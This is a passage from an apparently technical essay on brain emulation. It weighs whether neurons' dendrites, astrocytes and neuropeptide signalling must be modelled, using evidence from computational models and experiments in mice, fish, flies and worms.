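The simplest kind of dendrite acts as a leaky cable. A current that enters far from the soma arrives there smaller, later and more spread out in time. But if the cable is passive, meaning that its electrical properties don't change with voltage, the response to several currents is just the sum of the responses to each:

V(t) = Σ_k ∫ K_k(s) · I_k(t − s) ds

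Here V is the soma's voltage relative to rest, I_k is the current entering at synapse k, and K_k is a fixed filter that depends on the synapse's position. A point neuron that applies K_k to each I_k produces exactly the same voltage. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) treats the point neuron as exact for passive dendrites, and otherwise as an approximation that holds when inputs are weak. A large, complicated dendritic tree is therefore not in itself a reason to use compartments.

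Real synapses open channels rather than injecting fixed currents. The current through a channel is g · (E − V_b), where g is how easily current flows, V_b is the voltage in that part of the branch and E is the voltage at which the current stops. When one input raises V_b, nearby inputs produce less current, so inputs that are close together add up to less than the sum of their separate effects. According to the review *Contribution of sublinear and supralinear dendritic integration to neuronal computations*, this "sublinear" summation is a prominent operation in dendrites and extends what a neuron can compute.

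NMDA receptors, which many excitatory synapses carry, have the opposite effect. At rest, magnesium ions block their channels, and a rise in voltage drives the ions out. In the version of the standard formula that Li, Sun and Zang (2026) use in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, the unblocked fraction at V millivolts is

G(V) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.077·V) / 3.57)

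About 1% of NMDA receptors are unblocked at −75 millivolts, 14% at −40 and 43% at −20. Unblocked receptors let in current, which raises the voltage and unblocks more of them. If enough neighbouring synapses are active, this feedback sustains itself and the branch produces an NMDA spike, a local rise in voltage that lasts for tens of milliseconds. In *Variable Dendritic Integration in Hippocampal CA3 Pyramidal Neurons* (2013), Makara and Magee triggered chosen synapses with light and found that the thin dendrites of these neurons strongly amplify simultaneous inputs, mainly through NMDA receptors.

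Dendrites also have sodium and calcium channels that let them produce their own spikes. In CA2, another region of the hippocampus, the outer dendrites receive input from the cortex. *Dendritic Na+ spikes enable cortical input to drive action potential output* (Sun, Srinivas and colleagues, 2014) found that this input can make the cell fire only by triggering sodium spikes in the dendrites. In the large pyramidal cells of cortical layer 5, inputs can set off a long calcium spike near the top of the apical dendrite, the main trunk that rises towards the brain's surface.

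In 2003 Poirazi, Brannon and Mel proposed treating a neuron with such branches as a small network:

y = g( Σ_j a_j · s( Σ_i w_ij · x_i ) )

Each branch j adds up its inputs x_i with weights w_ij and passes the total through an S-shaped curve s. The soma adds up the branches with weights a_j and converts the result into a firing rate y through g. If s were a straight line, the formula would reduce to a single weighted sum, which is a point neuron. With an S-shaped s, ten active synapses can trigger a local spike if they are on one branch, but not if they are spread over ten. The 2023 review *Dendrites and Efficiency* credits this work with showing that a pyramidal neuron needs at least two such layers. Studies of this generation predicted only a neuron's average firing rate, which is much easier to predict than the timing of its spikes.

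### The exclusive-or example

Exclusive or, or XOR, is the function that is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It is the standard example of something a single point neuron can't compute. Suppose a unit fires when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ θ

where each x is 0 or 1. The unit must stay silent without input, so θ > 0. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ ≥ θ and w₂ ≥ θ. But then w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ > θ, so it also fires when both inputs are on.

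The two-layer neuron has the same limitation if all its synapses are excitatory and its response curves only rise, because adding an input can never lower the output. Overcoming the limitation requires some part of the cell to respond less when it receives more input.

Gidon and colleagues (2020) found such a response in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*. They recorded from the soma and apical dendrite of pyramidal neurons in slices of human cortex. The dendrites produced spikes that were largest when a stimulus just reached threshold and shrank as the stimulus grew stronger. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that blocking calcium stopped these spikes but blocking sodium did not.

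The group then built the response into a detailed computer model. Li and colleagues, who reuse it, scale the calcium current by

K(v) = exp[ −(v − v_th) / (0.3 · (v_th − v_rest)) ]

where v is the branch's voltage when the spike starts, v_th is the threshold of −36 millivolts and v_rest is the resting voltage of −75. Suppose that either input alone brings the branch exactly to threshold. Then K = 1 and the branch produces a full-sized spike. If both inputs together push the voltage 20 millivolts higher, K falls to about 0.18. With no input there is no spike at all. The branch therefore responds strongly to one input and weakly to two, as XOR requires.

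Researchers recorded the shrinking calcium spike in human tissue, but they showed the XOR computation only in the model, and only in its apical dendrite. According to the review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, the model's soma behaved like an "or", firing when one or more inputs were present. Matthew Larkum, one of the study's senior scientists, said in a news item republished by ECN Berlin that researchers still lacked information about how these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active.

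Li and colleagues tested whether a dendrite could still compute XOR with messier input, and whether the result would reach the soma. They simulated three human neurons, activating each synapse at random times. In repeated tests on one of the neurons, the full XOR pattern appeared in 18 to 20 of every 20 runs, whether measured in the dendrite or the soma. When all the synapses were active at the same instant, XOR failed completely. The suppression that XOR requires depends on a sustained high voltage that stops the cell from producing further spikes, and a single volley of input fades too quickly to maintain that voltage. The simulations had no inhibitory synapses, and Li and colleagues say the mechanism still needs direct testing in real neurons.

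In these simulations, the high voltage spreads from the dendrite and silences the whole cell. A point neuron could also compute XOR if its firing rate fell at very high input, so XOR in a neuron's output doesn't by itself show that a model needs compartments. A model does need them if one branch can be blocked while the others keep working.

A circuit of point neurons can also compute XOR, by using an inhibitory neuron that responds only when both inputs are active. But someone emulating a particular brain can't add neurons to perform computations that the simplified cells can't. If a dendrite computes XOR in the original brain, a model that keeps the wiring but replaces the cell with a simple threshold unit will lose that computation.

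### How large a network does it take to imitate a neuron?

Beniaguev, Segev and London measured a neuron's complexity by the size of the artificial network needed to imitate it (*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, preprint 2020, published in *Neuron* in 2021). They used a detailed model of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell, with a dozen ion channels in each dendritic compartment, and sent random inputs to synapses across its dendrites. The artificial network received the same inputs and had to predict whether the modeled cell would fire in each millisecond.

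A network with one hidden unit could imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron, but the pyramidal cell required seven layers with 128 channels each. The seven-layer network had an AUC of 0.991, which means that if you picked one millisecond with a spike and one without at random, it would rate the one with the spike as more likely to contain a spike 99.1% of the time. A single layer of 128 hidden units did equally well on a version of the cell without NMDA receptors. In that version, inputs to the outermost apical branches had almost no influence on the predicted spikes.

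These results led to the claim that a cortical neuron is equivalent to a deep network. *In the Spotlight*, published by ELSC, the Jerusalem research centre where Beniaguev and colleagues work, equates one neuron with 600 to 900 artificial point neurons. The researchers themselves more cautiously call the size of their network an upper bound, because a smaller one might exist that their training failed to find.

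Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same cell on the same data using a model with far fewer adjustable parameters. Their "ELM neuron" has internal memory units that each fade at their own rate. At every step, a small network combines the new input with the current memories to update them.

| Model | Adjustable numbers needed to imitate the cell |
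|---|---|
| Beniaguev's deep network | about 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| ELM neuron | about 53,000 |
| ELM neuron with branches | about 8,000 |

The version with branches first adds up neighbouring inputs, as though they shared a dendrite. The cell has 1,278 inputs, so even a point neuron would need 1,278 weights, one for each input. By this count, the imitation is only about six times as complex as a point neuron. Much of the first network's size probably came from its lack of memory from one moment to the next, which meant it had to work out the cell's state afresh from a stretch of recent input.

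The small imitation is still not a point neuron. It needed 10 to 20 memory units, whereas a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has only its voltage. It also did much worse when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer in which inputs interact. It could add up inputs within a branch almost linearly, but only if the grouped inputs were real neighbours on the dendrite. The result closely resembles the two-layer model of 2003 with memory added.

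The number of layers in an imitation depends as much on the imitation's design as on the neuron. The experiment shows that a simple point neuron can't reproduce the model cell's response to random input at millisecond precision. It doesn't show that a living brain ever sends such a cell the inputs that produce these complex responses.

An AUC of 0.991 is also less impressive than it sounds, because spikes are rare. A neuron that fires once a second has 999 silent milliseconds for every millisecond with a spike. If a model wrongly predicts a spike in 1% of the silent milliseconds, it makes about ten false predictions for each real spike. Before using such substitutes in an emulation, I would want to see thousands of them connected and compared with the same network of detailed cell models.

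Fitted substitutes are attractive because they can run several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed cell. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* describes another substitute, which reproduces how NMDA receptors amplify inputs that arrive close together. But a substitute inherits any mistakes in the detailed model it learned from. Most of its parameters also have no direct biological meaning, so it may not be obvious which ones to change when a synapse grows stronger. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that learning should alter only the first layer of their network, where the synapses connect, and leave the deeper layers fixed. That would suit an emulation well if experience changes only the synapses and not the dendrites' own properties.

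### Simpler models under realistic input

A dendrite's response to a few synapses in a dish is a poor guide to its response to hundreds of them in an animal. Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, using a detailed model of a pyramidal cell from layer 2/3 of mouse visual cortex. Changing the proportion of NMDA receptors greatly altered the model cell's response to a short train of inputs, but hardly affected its response to sustained, lifelike input.

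The group adjusted the inputs until voltages in the model's dendrites resembled recordings from living mice. They then tried to predict the soma's voltage with a series of simplified models, from least to most complex. A single unit that summed all its inputs explained about 90% of the variance. Dividing the tree into 23 units, each with its own nonlinear response, raised this to only 91.5%. Across a wide range of other inputs, including some that were unlikely in a real animal, simple summation explained at least 80%.

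Two other cell types gave similar results. For a granule cell of the cerebellum, which has a few short dendrites, linear summation explained 95%. For a pyramidal cell from CA1, another region of the hippocampus, a single unit explained more than 90%, and a two-layer model with five units explained more than 95%.

Active dendrites still had an effect. When Ujfalussy and colleagues made the layer 2/3 dendrites passive, simple summation still worked, but the best-fitting filters for excitatory inputs became smaller and shorter. NMDA receptors had mostly changed the strength and duration of each input's effect, which a point neuron can capture in its fitted filters. Filters calculated from the shape of the dendritic tree alone would be wrong.

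A model that explains 90% of the variance still has a typical error about a third as large as the voltage's own typical fluctuation (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). The group had also removed the cell's spikes to study the voltage beneath them. A difference of a millivolt or two can determine whether a neuron close to its threshold fires, and the extra units helped most in predicting large rises in voltage, which are the ones likely to cause firing. This partly reconciles the result with Beniaguev's, which concerned exact spikes in a larger cell. In an emulation, such errors could also accumulate because, unlike the brain's noise, they would be consistent.

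What matters in the end is whether a whole network behaves differently after its neurons lose their dendrites. Rössert, Pozzorini and colleagues (2016), in *Automated point-neuron simplification of data-driven microcircuit models*, tested this on the Blue Brain Project's model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 detailed neurons. They moved every synapse to the soma and passed its current through a filter to make up for the lost dendrite:

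τ · di/dt = −i + w · i_syn

Here i_syn is the current at the original synapse, i is the current delivered to the soma, w sets how much the dendrite weakens the signal, and τ sets how much the dendrite slows it. The group measured w and τ while the network was active, so the filters included some of the average effect of the active dendrites. They then replaced each neuron with a point neuron that had 14 fitted parameters.

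The simplified network agreed well with the detailed one in most tests. It was slightly more "subcritical", meaning that activity was a little less likely to spread and sustain itself. For 6,412 neurons, about a fifth of the total, the fit failed a quality check, in some cases because the cell had fired too rarely. The group gave each of these neurons a fitted model from another cell of its type. This is reasonable for a generic piece of cortex, but in a copy of one person's brain it would erase whatever made those cells unusual.

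Rössert and colleagues also fitted everything around an "operating point", a state chosen to resemble normal waking activity. A point neuron fitted to that state may be inaccurate during deep sleep or a seizure, or whenever inputs arrive in unusually tight clusters. The reference was a detailed model of rat cortex, so the comparison couldn't reveal errors caused by omitting features that the detailed model also lacked, such as the calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues later found in human cells.

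A group at the Allen Institute in Seattle went further by comparing models at both levels with recordings from animals. The group fitted detailed neurons and point neurons to the same recordings of single cells (Billeh, Cai and colleagues, 2019, abstract for the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*). It used them to build two versions of the mouse's primary visual cortex, each with 230,000 neurons, and tested their activity against large-scale recordings (Arkhipov, Billeh and colleagues, 2020, *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*). In the full paper, published in *Neuron* in 2020, the two versions had similar distributions of firing rates.

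This is good evidence that compartments are unnecessary for predicting how active each type of neuron is, but weaker evidence that an emulation can omit them. The modellers tuned the connection strengths to make the networks match the data, which can hide differences between neuron models. Two networks can also have the same firing rates while different neurons respond to a given picture.

*Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* compares artificial networks whose layers contain point neurons with ones whose layers contain branched neurons and have the same number of weights. A neuron with K branches has K times as many inputs, so keeping the number of weights equal means reducing the number of neurons by a factor of √K. With four branches each, half as many neurons have to send signals to the next layer. *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for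 shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026) finds that the role of a dendritic tree's shape varies with the conditions. These results may explain why evolution favoured branching neurons, but they don't show how much an emulation loses without them, because its builders can't choose how many neurons the brain has.

### Dendrites in living animals and in humans

Recordings from behaving animals are beginning to show how often dendrites act on their own. Raus Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*, measured calcium in the apical dendrites and somas of hippocampal cells while mice moved through a virtual environment. Dendritic activity was generally synchronous with activity in the soma, but less so farther from the soma. They also saw two kinds of active dendritic event, slow ones that involved the whole cell and fast ones that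 were much weaker in the soma than in the dendrite.

You would expect the synchrony if a point neuron were a fair approximation most of the time. But spikes also travel backwards from the soma into the dendrites and raise calcium there, so part of the synchrony may reflect the cell's output rather than how it combined its inputs. The fast events are harder to reproduce with a point neuron, and their importance depends on how often they determine whether the cell fires.

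Voltage is a better measure than calcium because it also shows small changes and the effects of inhibition. *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo* reports voltage imaging in layer 2/3 cells of living mice, where single synaptic signals shrank greatly as they travelled along the dendrites. A point neuron model can account for this by giving distant synapses smaller weights. But the electrical isolation that shrinks these signals also lets a branch reach a high voltage while the rest of the cell stays near rest, which makes local spikes possible. According to the review *Voltage imaging as a window into neural computation*, researchers still have to trade speed against the number of cells and the length of the recording, so nobody has yet recorded every input to a cortical neuron together with its output.

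In the meantime, detailed models can help interpret the recordings. *Analysis of dendritic input currents during place field dynamics* (Fogel and Ujfalussy, 2026) presents a method for tracing how much each current in a simulated dendrite contributes to the voltage at the soma. Modellers could use it to find branches whose local events rarely have much effect on the soma, and merge those first.

Most of this evidence comes from rodents, and human neurons are larger. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a 2026 review, gives an average total dendrite length of 11.6 millimetres for human layer 2/3 pyramidal cells and 5.5 for rodent ones. In CA3, the averages are 12.5 for humans, 7.5 for rats and 6.5 for mice. Longer dendrites might leave more branches isolated from the soma and able to act independently. If so, a point-neuron model that works for a mouse cell could fail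 for the corresponding human cell.

But longer dendrites aren't necessarily more isolated from the soma. *Enhanced Distal Signaling in Human Hippocampal Neurons despite Lower Intrinsic Excitability* reports that distant inputs are more effective in human hippocampal cells than in those of mice, even though the human cells have more branches. *Of mice and men* finds that the shape of human dendrites also produces more complex networks, but this complexity lies in which cells connect, and a connectome already records that.

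Unusual calcium spikes also occur in rats. *Distinct dendritic Ca2+ spike forms produce opposing input-output transformations* (Magó, Kis and colleagues, 2021) reports different forms of calcium spike in rat CA3 cells, with opposite effects on the cell's output. So an emulation may need different dendritic parameters for cells of the same type, even within one region of one brain.

### Which neurons need more than a point?

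The dendrites of cerebellar granule cells probably don't perform computations of their own, since the cells are compact and linear summation describes them well. These cells make up most of the neurons in the human brain, so an emulation could represent most neurons as points even if every pyramidal cell needed multiple compartments. This would save less computing than you would expect from the number of cells, because each granule cell has only a few synapses.

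For rodent layer 2/3 cells, a point neuron with a separately fitted filter for each kind and position of synapse seems a reasonable starting model. CA1 cells seem to need a few nonlinear branches, perhaps about five. I expect models of CA2 and CA3 cells to need at least a separate outer dendrite that can produce its own spikes. The case for a more elaborate model is strongest for layer 5 cells, which may need either compartments for the apical and lower branches or a fitted substitute such as the branched ELM neuron. Nobody has shown that these cells need the hundreds of compartments in a typical detailed model, and each compartment adds to the computation needed to run the emulation.

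Human layer 2/3 cells are the most uncertain case. If the calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues recorded are common in waking people and differ from branch to branch, a rodent-style point neuron will mispredict when these cells fire. A modified point neuron may be enough if the spikes are rare or affect the whole cell at once.

These judgements concern only how a neuron turns inputs into spikes. Local dendritic events also help trigger changes in synapses, so an emulation that learns may need compartments in cells that an emulation with fixed synapses could model without them.

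A scan can record dendrites in detail before anyone decides whether an emulation must model them. Electron microscope images show the shape of every dendrite and the position of each synapse, and storing that information along with the connectome takes little extra effort. But the strength of local spikes also depends on how ion channels are distributed along a branch, which the images don't show. Unless that distribution is much the same in all cells of a type, the scan also needs molecular labels.

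Zanichelli and colleagues recommend finding out which details matter by first collecting everything about small animals (worms, larval zebrafish and flies). This strategy leaves a gap for dendrites, because those animals have no cortical pyramidal cells. Settling the question would require a piece of mouse cortex in which researchers had recorded and then mapped the same neurons. They could then apply Sandberg and Bostrom's "gold standard" method, starting with detailed cells and merging compartments until the predictions for individual neurons became noticeably worse. They would still need to check the answer in human tissue, where the dendrites are about twice as long and the calcium spikes may behave differently.

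## Do glial cells and diffuse chemical signals have to be modelled?

None of the fly, worm, fish or mouse models described so far contains a glial cell, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that modellers still largely leave out neuromodulation too. These omissions matter because glial cells do more than feed neurons and clean up after them, and because neuromodulator levels change. In fish, flies and mice, glial cells called astrocytes respond to a burst of noradrenaline by changing what neurons do. In crabs, the same wiring diagram produces different rhythms under different neuromodulators. An emulation therefore needs some extra variables, but it is less clear whether a few slow ones, each shared by a great many cells, would be enough.

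### From a transmitter to a changed synapse

Astrocytes are bushy cells whose fine branches, called processes, wrap around synapses. The review *Astrocytes, Noradrenaline, α1-Adrenoreceptors, and Neuromodulation* reports that up to 90% of the synapses in mouse cortex have an astrocyte process beside them. One human astrocyte can reach up to 2 million synapses, according to Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge* (2026). Astrocytes don't fire spikes. Researchers follow their activity by measuring the calcium inside them.

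A transmitter such as glutamate or noradrenaline binds to a receptor on an astrocyte's surface. *Novel astrocyte targets* describes how the receptor then activates an enzyme that makes a small messenger molecule, IP3, which opens channels in the cell's internal calcium stores. Calcium in the cell rises for seconds or minutes, and the rise can spread to neighbouring astrocytes. It can also make the astrocyte release substances called gliotransmitters, which act on nearby neurons. One of them is ATP, which enzymes outside the cell break down into adenosine. Adenosine makes many synapses release less transmitter.

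Astrocytes also remove excess potassium and used neurotransmitter, and they supply neurons with fuel. Noradrenaline can make them release lactate, which supports neurons while a memory forms, according to *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior*. An emulation can mostly leave out these functions, because simulated neurons never run short of fuel. It would have to include them only where a shortage limits what the real neurons do.

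### Mice without the signal

For years, the best evidence against the importance of astrocyte signalling came from mice that lacked most of it. Astrocytes have only one type of IP3-operated calcium channel, type 2, and neurons don't depend on it, so deleting its gene should stop the astrocytes' calcium signals without affecting the neurons. In *Hippocampal Short- and Long-Term Plasticity Are Not Modulated by Astrocyte Ca2+ Signaling* (2010), Agulhon, Fiacco and McCarthy used one line of mice in which they could increase these signals and another that lacked them. They found that neither change affected excitatory transmission or plasticity in the hippocampus.

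In *Astrocyte IP3R2-dependent Ca2+ signaling is not a major modulator of neuronal pathways*, Petravicz, Boyt and McCarthy (2014) tested whether this signalling affects behaviour. They deleted the IP3R2 gene mainly in astrocytes and applied a mixture of three drugs that normally raises calcium. In control mice, 84 of 97 astrocytes responded, compared with 2 of 63 in the knockouts. The knockout mice nevertheless behaved normally in tests of anxiety, movement, startle and maze learning. There was also no difference in how long the mice stopped struggling when hung by the tail, a rough measure of giving up. Petravicz and colleagues concluded that gliotransmission is unlikely to be a major influence on behaviour.

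The experiment was careful, and the testers didn't know which mice were knockouts. But it measured calcium in the astrocytes' cell bodies. Srinivasan and colleagues reported in 2015 that most of the calcium fluctuations occur in the cells' processes and persist there in mice without the type 2 channel. The knockout mice therefore had more astrocyte calcium signalling than the experiment suggested.

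Other researchers have found effects of the same deletion by measuring other things. Navarrete and colleagues (2012), in *Astrocytes Mediate In Vivo Cholinergic-Induced Synaptic Plasticity*, found that it altered the lasting strengthening of hippocampal synapses caused by the transmitter acetylcholine. *Impairments in remote memory* (2019) reports poorer long-term memory, and *Astrocyte store released calcium modulates structural synapse development and circuit output* reports changes in how synapses in the visual system develop. The last two effects involve slow processes, so a short battery of tests can easily miss them.

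Even a normal knockout mouse would be only limited evidence that an emulation can leave out the signal. The mouse has lived without the signal for most of its life, so its synapses may have adjusted. An emulation without astrocytes would copy synapses that developed with working astrocytes, so the loss would be sudden. An experiment that suddenly blocks the signal in a normal adult is a closer comparison.

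The 2021 review *Potential and Realized Impact of Astroglia Ca2+ Dynamics on Circuit Function* says the most convincing evidence would come from watching astrocytes' calcium in an awake animal, reducing it by a genetic change in astrocytes alone, and showing that the circuit or the behaviour then changes. All of this is much easier in larval zebrafish because they are transparent.

### Fish that give up

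A zebrafish larva in a current swims to hold its position. Mu and colleagues (2019), in *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, put larvae in a virtual current and then changed the setup so that swimming no longer seemed to move the fish. The fish struggled harder, went passive after some tens of seconds, and later tried again. Certain noradrenaline neurons fired when swimming failed, and calcium built up in the fish's astrocytes as the failures added up. Activating the astrocytes made the fish stop swimming. Quanta Magazine reports that the fish kept swimming when their astrocytes were disabled with a laser.

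Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, traced the signal from the astrocytes to the neurons. They found that noradrenaline first makes the fish swim harder and later makes it stop, through different receptors. A drug that abolishes the astrocytes' calcium response to noradrenaline reduced the passivity but left the burst of effort unchanged. Blocking another class of noradrenaline receptor weakened the burst.

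A fluorescent sensor showed ATP rising outside the astrocytes during futile swimming. Every calcium event in the astrocytes came with a rise in ATP, but neuronal activity did not reliably predict one. Activating the astrocytes raised ATP even after the researchers silenced the neurons. Adding a pump that removes calcium to the astrocytes alone reduced the ATP and shortened the time the fish stayed passive. Blocking an enzyme that converts ATP to adenosine also reduced passivity, as did caffeine. The adenosine appears to excite a group of hindbrain neurons that suppress swimming.

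Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of these drugs have other effects, and directly removing adenosine reduced passivity only slightly. But the experiments interfered with the pathway at almost every step, and the calcium pump acted only in astrocytes, so neurons alone seem unlikely to explain all of the results.

A very simple model is enough to give the sequence of struggle and surrender. Let u be the activity of the noradrenaline neurons and a the state of the astrocytes, with

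τ · da/dt = −a + u, and drive to swim = k₁u − k₂a.

Suppose u jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. The drive starts at k₁, falls as a rises, and reaches zero at time τ · ln[k₂ / (k₂ − k₁)], provided k₂ is larger than k₁. With illustrative values of k₂ = 2k₁ and τ = 20 seconds, the fish gives up after about 14 seconds. The model needs the variable a because the same noradrenaline activity promotes swimming at first and suppresses it later, which no fixed parameter linking u to swimming can reproduce.

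By the test in the first section, a fish emulation therefore has to track this state and needs a rule for it. The scan does not have to measure it, because it depends on the recent activity of the noradrenaline neurons and fades within a minute or so. One value for the whole hindbrain might be enough. *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* shows that the same neurons also drive astrocytes across the brain when oxygen is low. Destroying those neurons greatly reduced the astrocytes' response, as you would expect from a broadcast signal.

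### The same pathway in mice and flies

Noradrenaline weakens excitatory synapses in the mouse hippocampus by making the sending neuron less likely to release transmitter. In *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*, Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that it does this through astrocytes, though most physiologists had assumed that it acts directly on neurons. They deleted the relevant receptor from one kind of cell at a time and tested slices of the tissue. The effect disappeared when astrocytes lacked the receptor but not when neurons did. Removing adenosine or blocking its receptors also abolished the effect, so the chemistry resembles that of the fish.

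The deletions were incomplete. The targeted neurons lost 46% of the intact gene by a rough genetic measure, so enough receptors might have survived to hide a role for neurons. But astrocytes lost only 37% by the same measure, and that was enough to remove the effect. When the group instead suppressed the astrocytes' calcium response by about 75%, about a fifth of the weakening remained. They attribute this to the incomplete block but allow that neurons might contribute 20 to 30%.

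Which cell has the receptor matters little for an emulation, provided that the model gets the size and timing of the effect right. When Lefton and colleagues stimulated noradrenaline fibres once a second, the synapses weakened within 20 seconds and recovered within two minutes of the stimulation ending. A modeller could build that delay into the synapse without modelling astrocytes. This shortcut works as long as noradrenaline alone determines what the astrocytes do.

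Experiments on fruit flies suggest that how astrocytes respond to neurotransmitters depends on which chemical signals they have recently received. *Adrenergic signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity* (Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2024) studied the nerve cord of fly larvae with the neurons silenced. The astrocytes responded to tyramine and octopamine, the fly's counterparts of noradrenaline, but not to dopamine, glutamate, acetylcholine or GABA. About three minutes after exposure to tyramine, they responded to all four.

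The group worked out the mechanism for dopamine. Astrocytes normally pull their dopamine receptors in from the cell surface, and tyramine stops this. Keeping the receptors at the surface can reverse dopamine's effect on the circuit. Dopamine usually reduced the activity of the larva's dopamine neurons, but increased it after a drug kept the receptors at the surface. The reversal disappeared when the astrocytes lacked the receptor. Larvae without the receptor also took longer to right themselves after being rolled onto their backs, although they crawled normally.

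A modeller can't reproduce this by adding a tyramine effect to a dopamine effect, because each depends on the other. The model needs a product of the two, roughly

astrocyte response = h · dopamine,

where h is close to zero in a calm animal and rises after arousal. That is still only one more slow variable. Cultured rat astrocytes behave similarly, but there noradrenaline made the cells respond to a dose of dopamine that had been slightly too weak. Guttenplan and colleagues leave open whether mammalian astrocytes have an on-off switch or something more like a volume control.

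### Can astrocytes hold part of a memory?

In all these experiments, the astrocytes' state lasts for minutes and depends on a broadcast signal. Two studies of fear memory in mice suggest that some astrocytes also have a state that lasts for days and differs from cell to cell.

In *Learning-associated astrocyte ensembles regulate memory recall*, Williamson and colleagues (2025) gave mice a foot shock in a particular chamber. Some hippocampal astrocytes responded by switching on *c-Fos*, a gene commonly used as a marker of recent activity. The researchers tagged these cells and later activated them artificially while the mice were in a harmless place. The mice froze as though they remembered the shock. Deleting another gene, *NFIA*, from the tagged astrocytes impaired recall of the event.

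The tagged astrocytes lay close to neurons that had also been active during learning, so artificially activating the astrocytes might have excited those neurons. The memory could still be stored entirely in the connections between the neurons. The deletion is better evidence that astrocytes play a role in normal recall, but that role could be only to help nearby neurons fire. Neither experiment shows that the astrocytes contain information about the event that is missing from the synapses.

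Dewa and colleagues (2025), in *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory*, examined astrocyte activity across the whole mouse brain. Fear training activated few astrocytes, but recalling the memory later activated many more. This response required both noradrenaline and input from neurons involved in the memory. In the day or so after the first experience, the astrocytes made more noradrenaline receptors, which prepared them to respond to a repetition. Interfering with the astrocytes' response made the memory less stable, and strengthening the response made mice afraid of places that had never been dangerous.

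This is harder for an emulation to handle than the fish temporarily giving up. Neural activity during learning may well determine which astrocytes change, so an emulation that was already running could compute the changes as they happened. But a scan taken the next day would have to find the receptors with molecular labels, because a wiring diagram does not show them. If the scan missed them, the emulation might start with recent emotional memories that were slightly too weak or too general. Older memories would presumably be less affected, though no one has shown how long the astrocytes' state lasts.

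Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2025) go much further in *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory*, which is a mathematical theory and not an experiment. It starts from the Hopfield network, a standard model in which N neurons store patterns in the strengths of their connections and can recover a whole pattern from part of it. In the new model, every synapse also has an astrocyte process with its own calcium level, and the processes influence one another. Leaving out some constants, the process at the synapse between neurons i and j follows

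τ · dp_ij/dt = −p_ij + κ(s_ij) + Σ_kl T_ijkl · ψ(p_kl)

where s_ij is the state of the synapse, p_kl is the calcium in another process, and T_ijkl is how strongly that process affects this one. The functions κ and ψ shape the signals. The memories are in T. To store patterns ξ^μ, whose entries are +1 or −1, one can set

T_ijkl = Σ_μ ξ_i^μ · ξ_j^μ · ξ_k^μ · ξ_l^μ.

Once the synapses and processes have settled, the network behaves as though its neurons interacted in groups of four. It can store a number of patterns proportional to N³, whereas an ordinary Hopfield network stores about 0.14N random patterns.

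The extra capacity comes from the extra entries in T. N³ patterns of N bits each contain about N⁴ bits, and T has N⁴ entries, so each entry stores roughly the same amount whatever the size of N. A network of 1,000 fully connected neurons would have about a million processes, as many as one large astrocyte might have. T would then have a trillion entries, or fewer if those that must be equal are counted only once. A real astrocyte would need some physical way to set a vast number of links between its branches and keep them set. Calcium does pass between neighbouring processes, but nobody has shown that an astrocyte can adjust each route separately and hold it for years.

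If the theory were right, a connectome could miss most of what a person remembers, and an emulation would need a map of the inside of each astrocyte. So far, the theory shows only that such a memory is mathematically possible. Researchers could test it by blocking calcium movement between an astrocyte's processes after learning, without disturbing the synapses, and checking whether the memory survives.

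### Signals outside the wiring

Neurons also send one another signals that wiring diagrams don't show. Many release neuropeptides and other modulators into the fluid between cells, and any cell within range that has the right receptor can respond. A molecule with diffusion coefficient D takes about L²/(6D) to spread a distance L. For a small molecule in brain tissue, D is very roughly 300 square micrometres a second, so the molecule takes about a fifth of a second to spread 20 micrometres and around nine minutes to spread a millimetre. Uptake or breakdown usually removes it long before it gets that far. Modulators reach distant regions quickly because neurons send out long, branching fibres that release them there.

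Randi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how much diffuse chemical signals matter in the worm. They activated single neurons with light while recording calcium from the other neurons in the head, repeating this in enough animals to cover 23,433 pairs. About 6% of the pairs showed a clear effect of one neuron on the other. The strengths and timings of these effects did not match predictions from the worm's anatomy.

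The group then repeated the experiment in mutant worms that can't properly release neuropeptides. Some of the responses disappeared, including some between neurons with no direct connection. The neuron RID, for example, has few outgoing synapses but makes several neuropeptides, and it activated cells with matching receptors. Some of these signals arrived in less than a second. The measured atlas also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy did.

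Unmeasured synapse strengths could explain part of the mismatch with anatomy, but not the responses that disappeared in the mutants. Chemical signals outside the synapses therefore account for at least some of the difficulty of modelling the worm.

Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues (2023) mapped such signals in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*. They combined data on which neurons make each peptide, which make its receptors, and which peptides bind to which receptors in biochemical tests. The possible connections through about 90 peptide-receptor pairs form a network far denser than the worm's synaptic one. Some of the most connected neurons in this network had attracted little study because they have few synapses.

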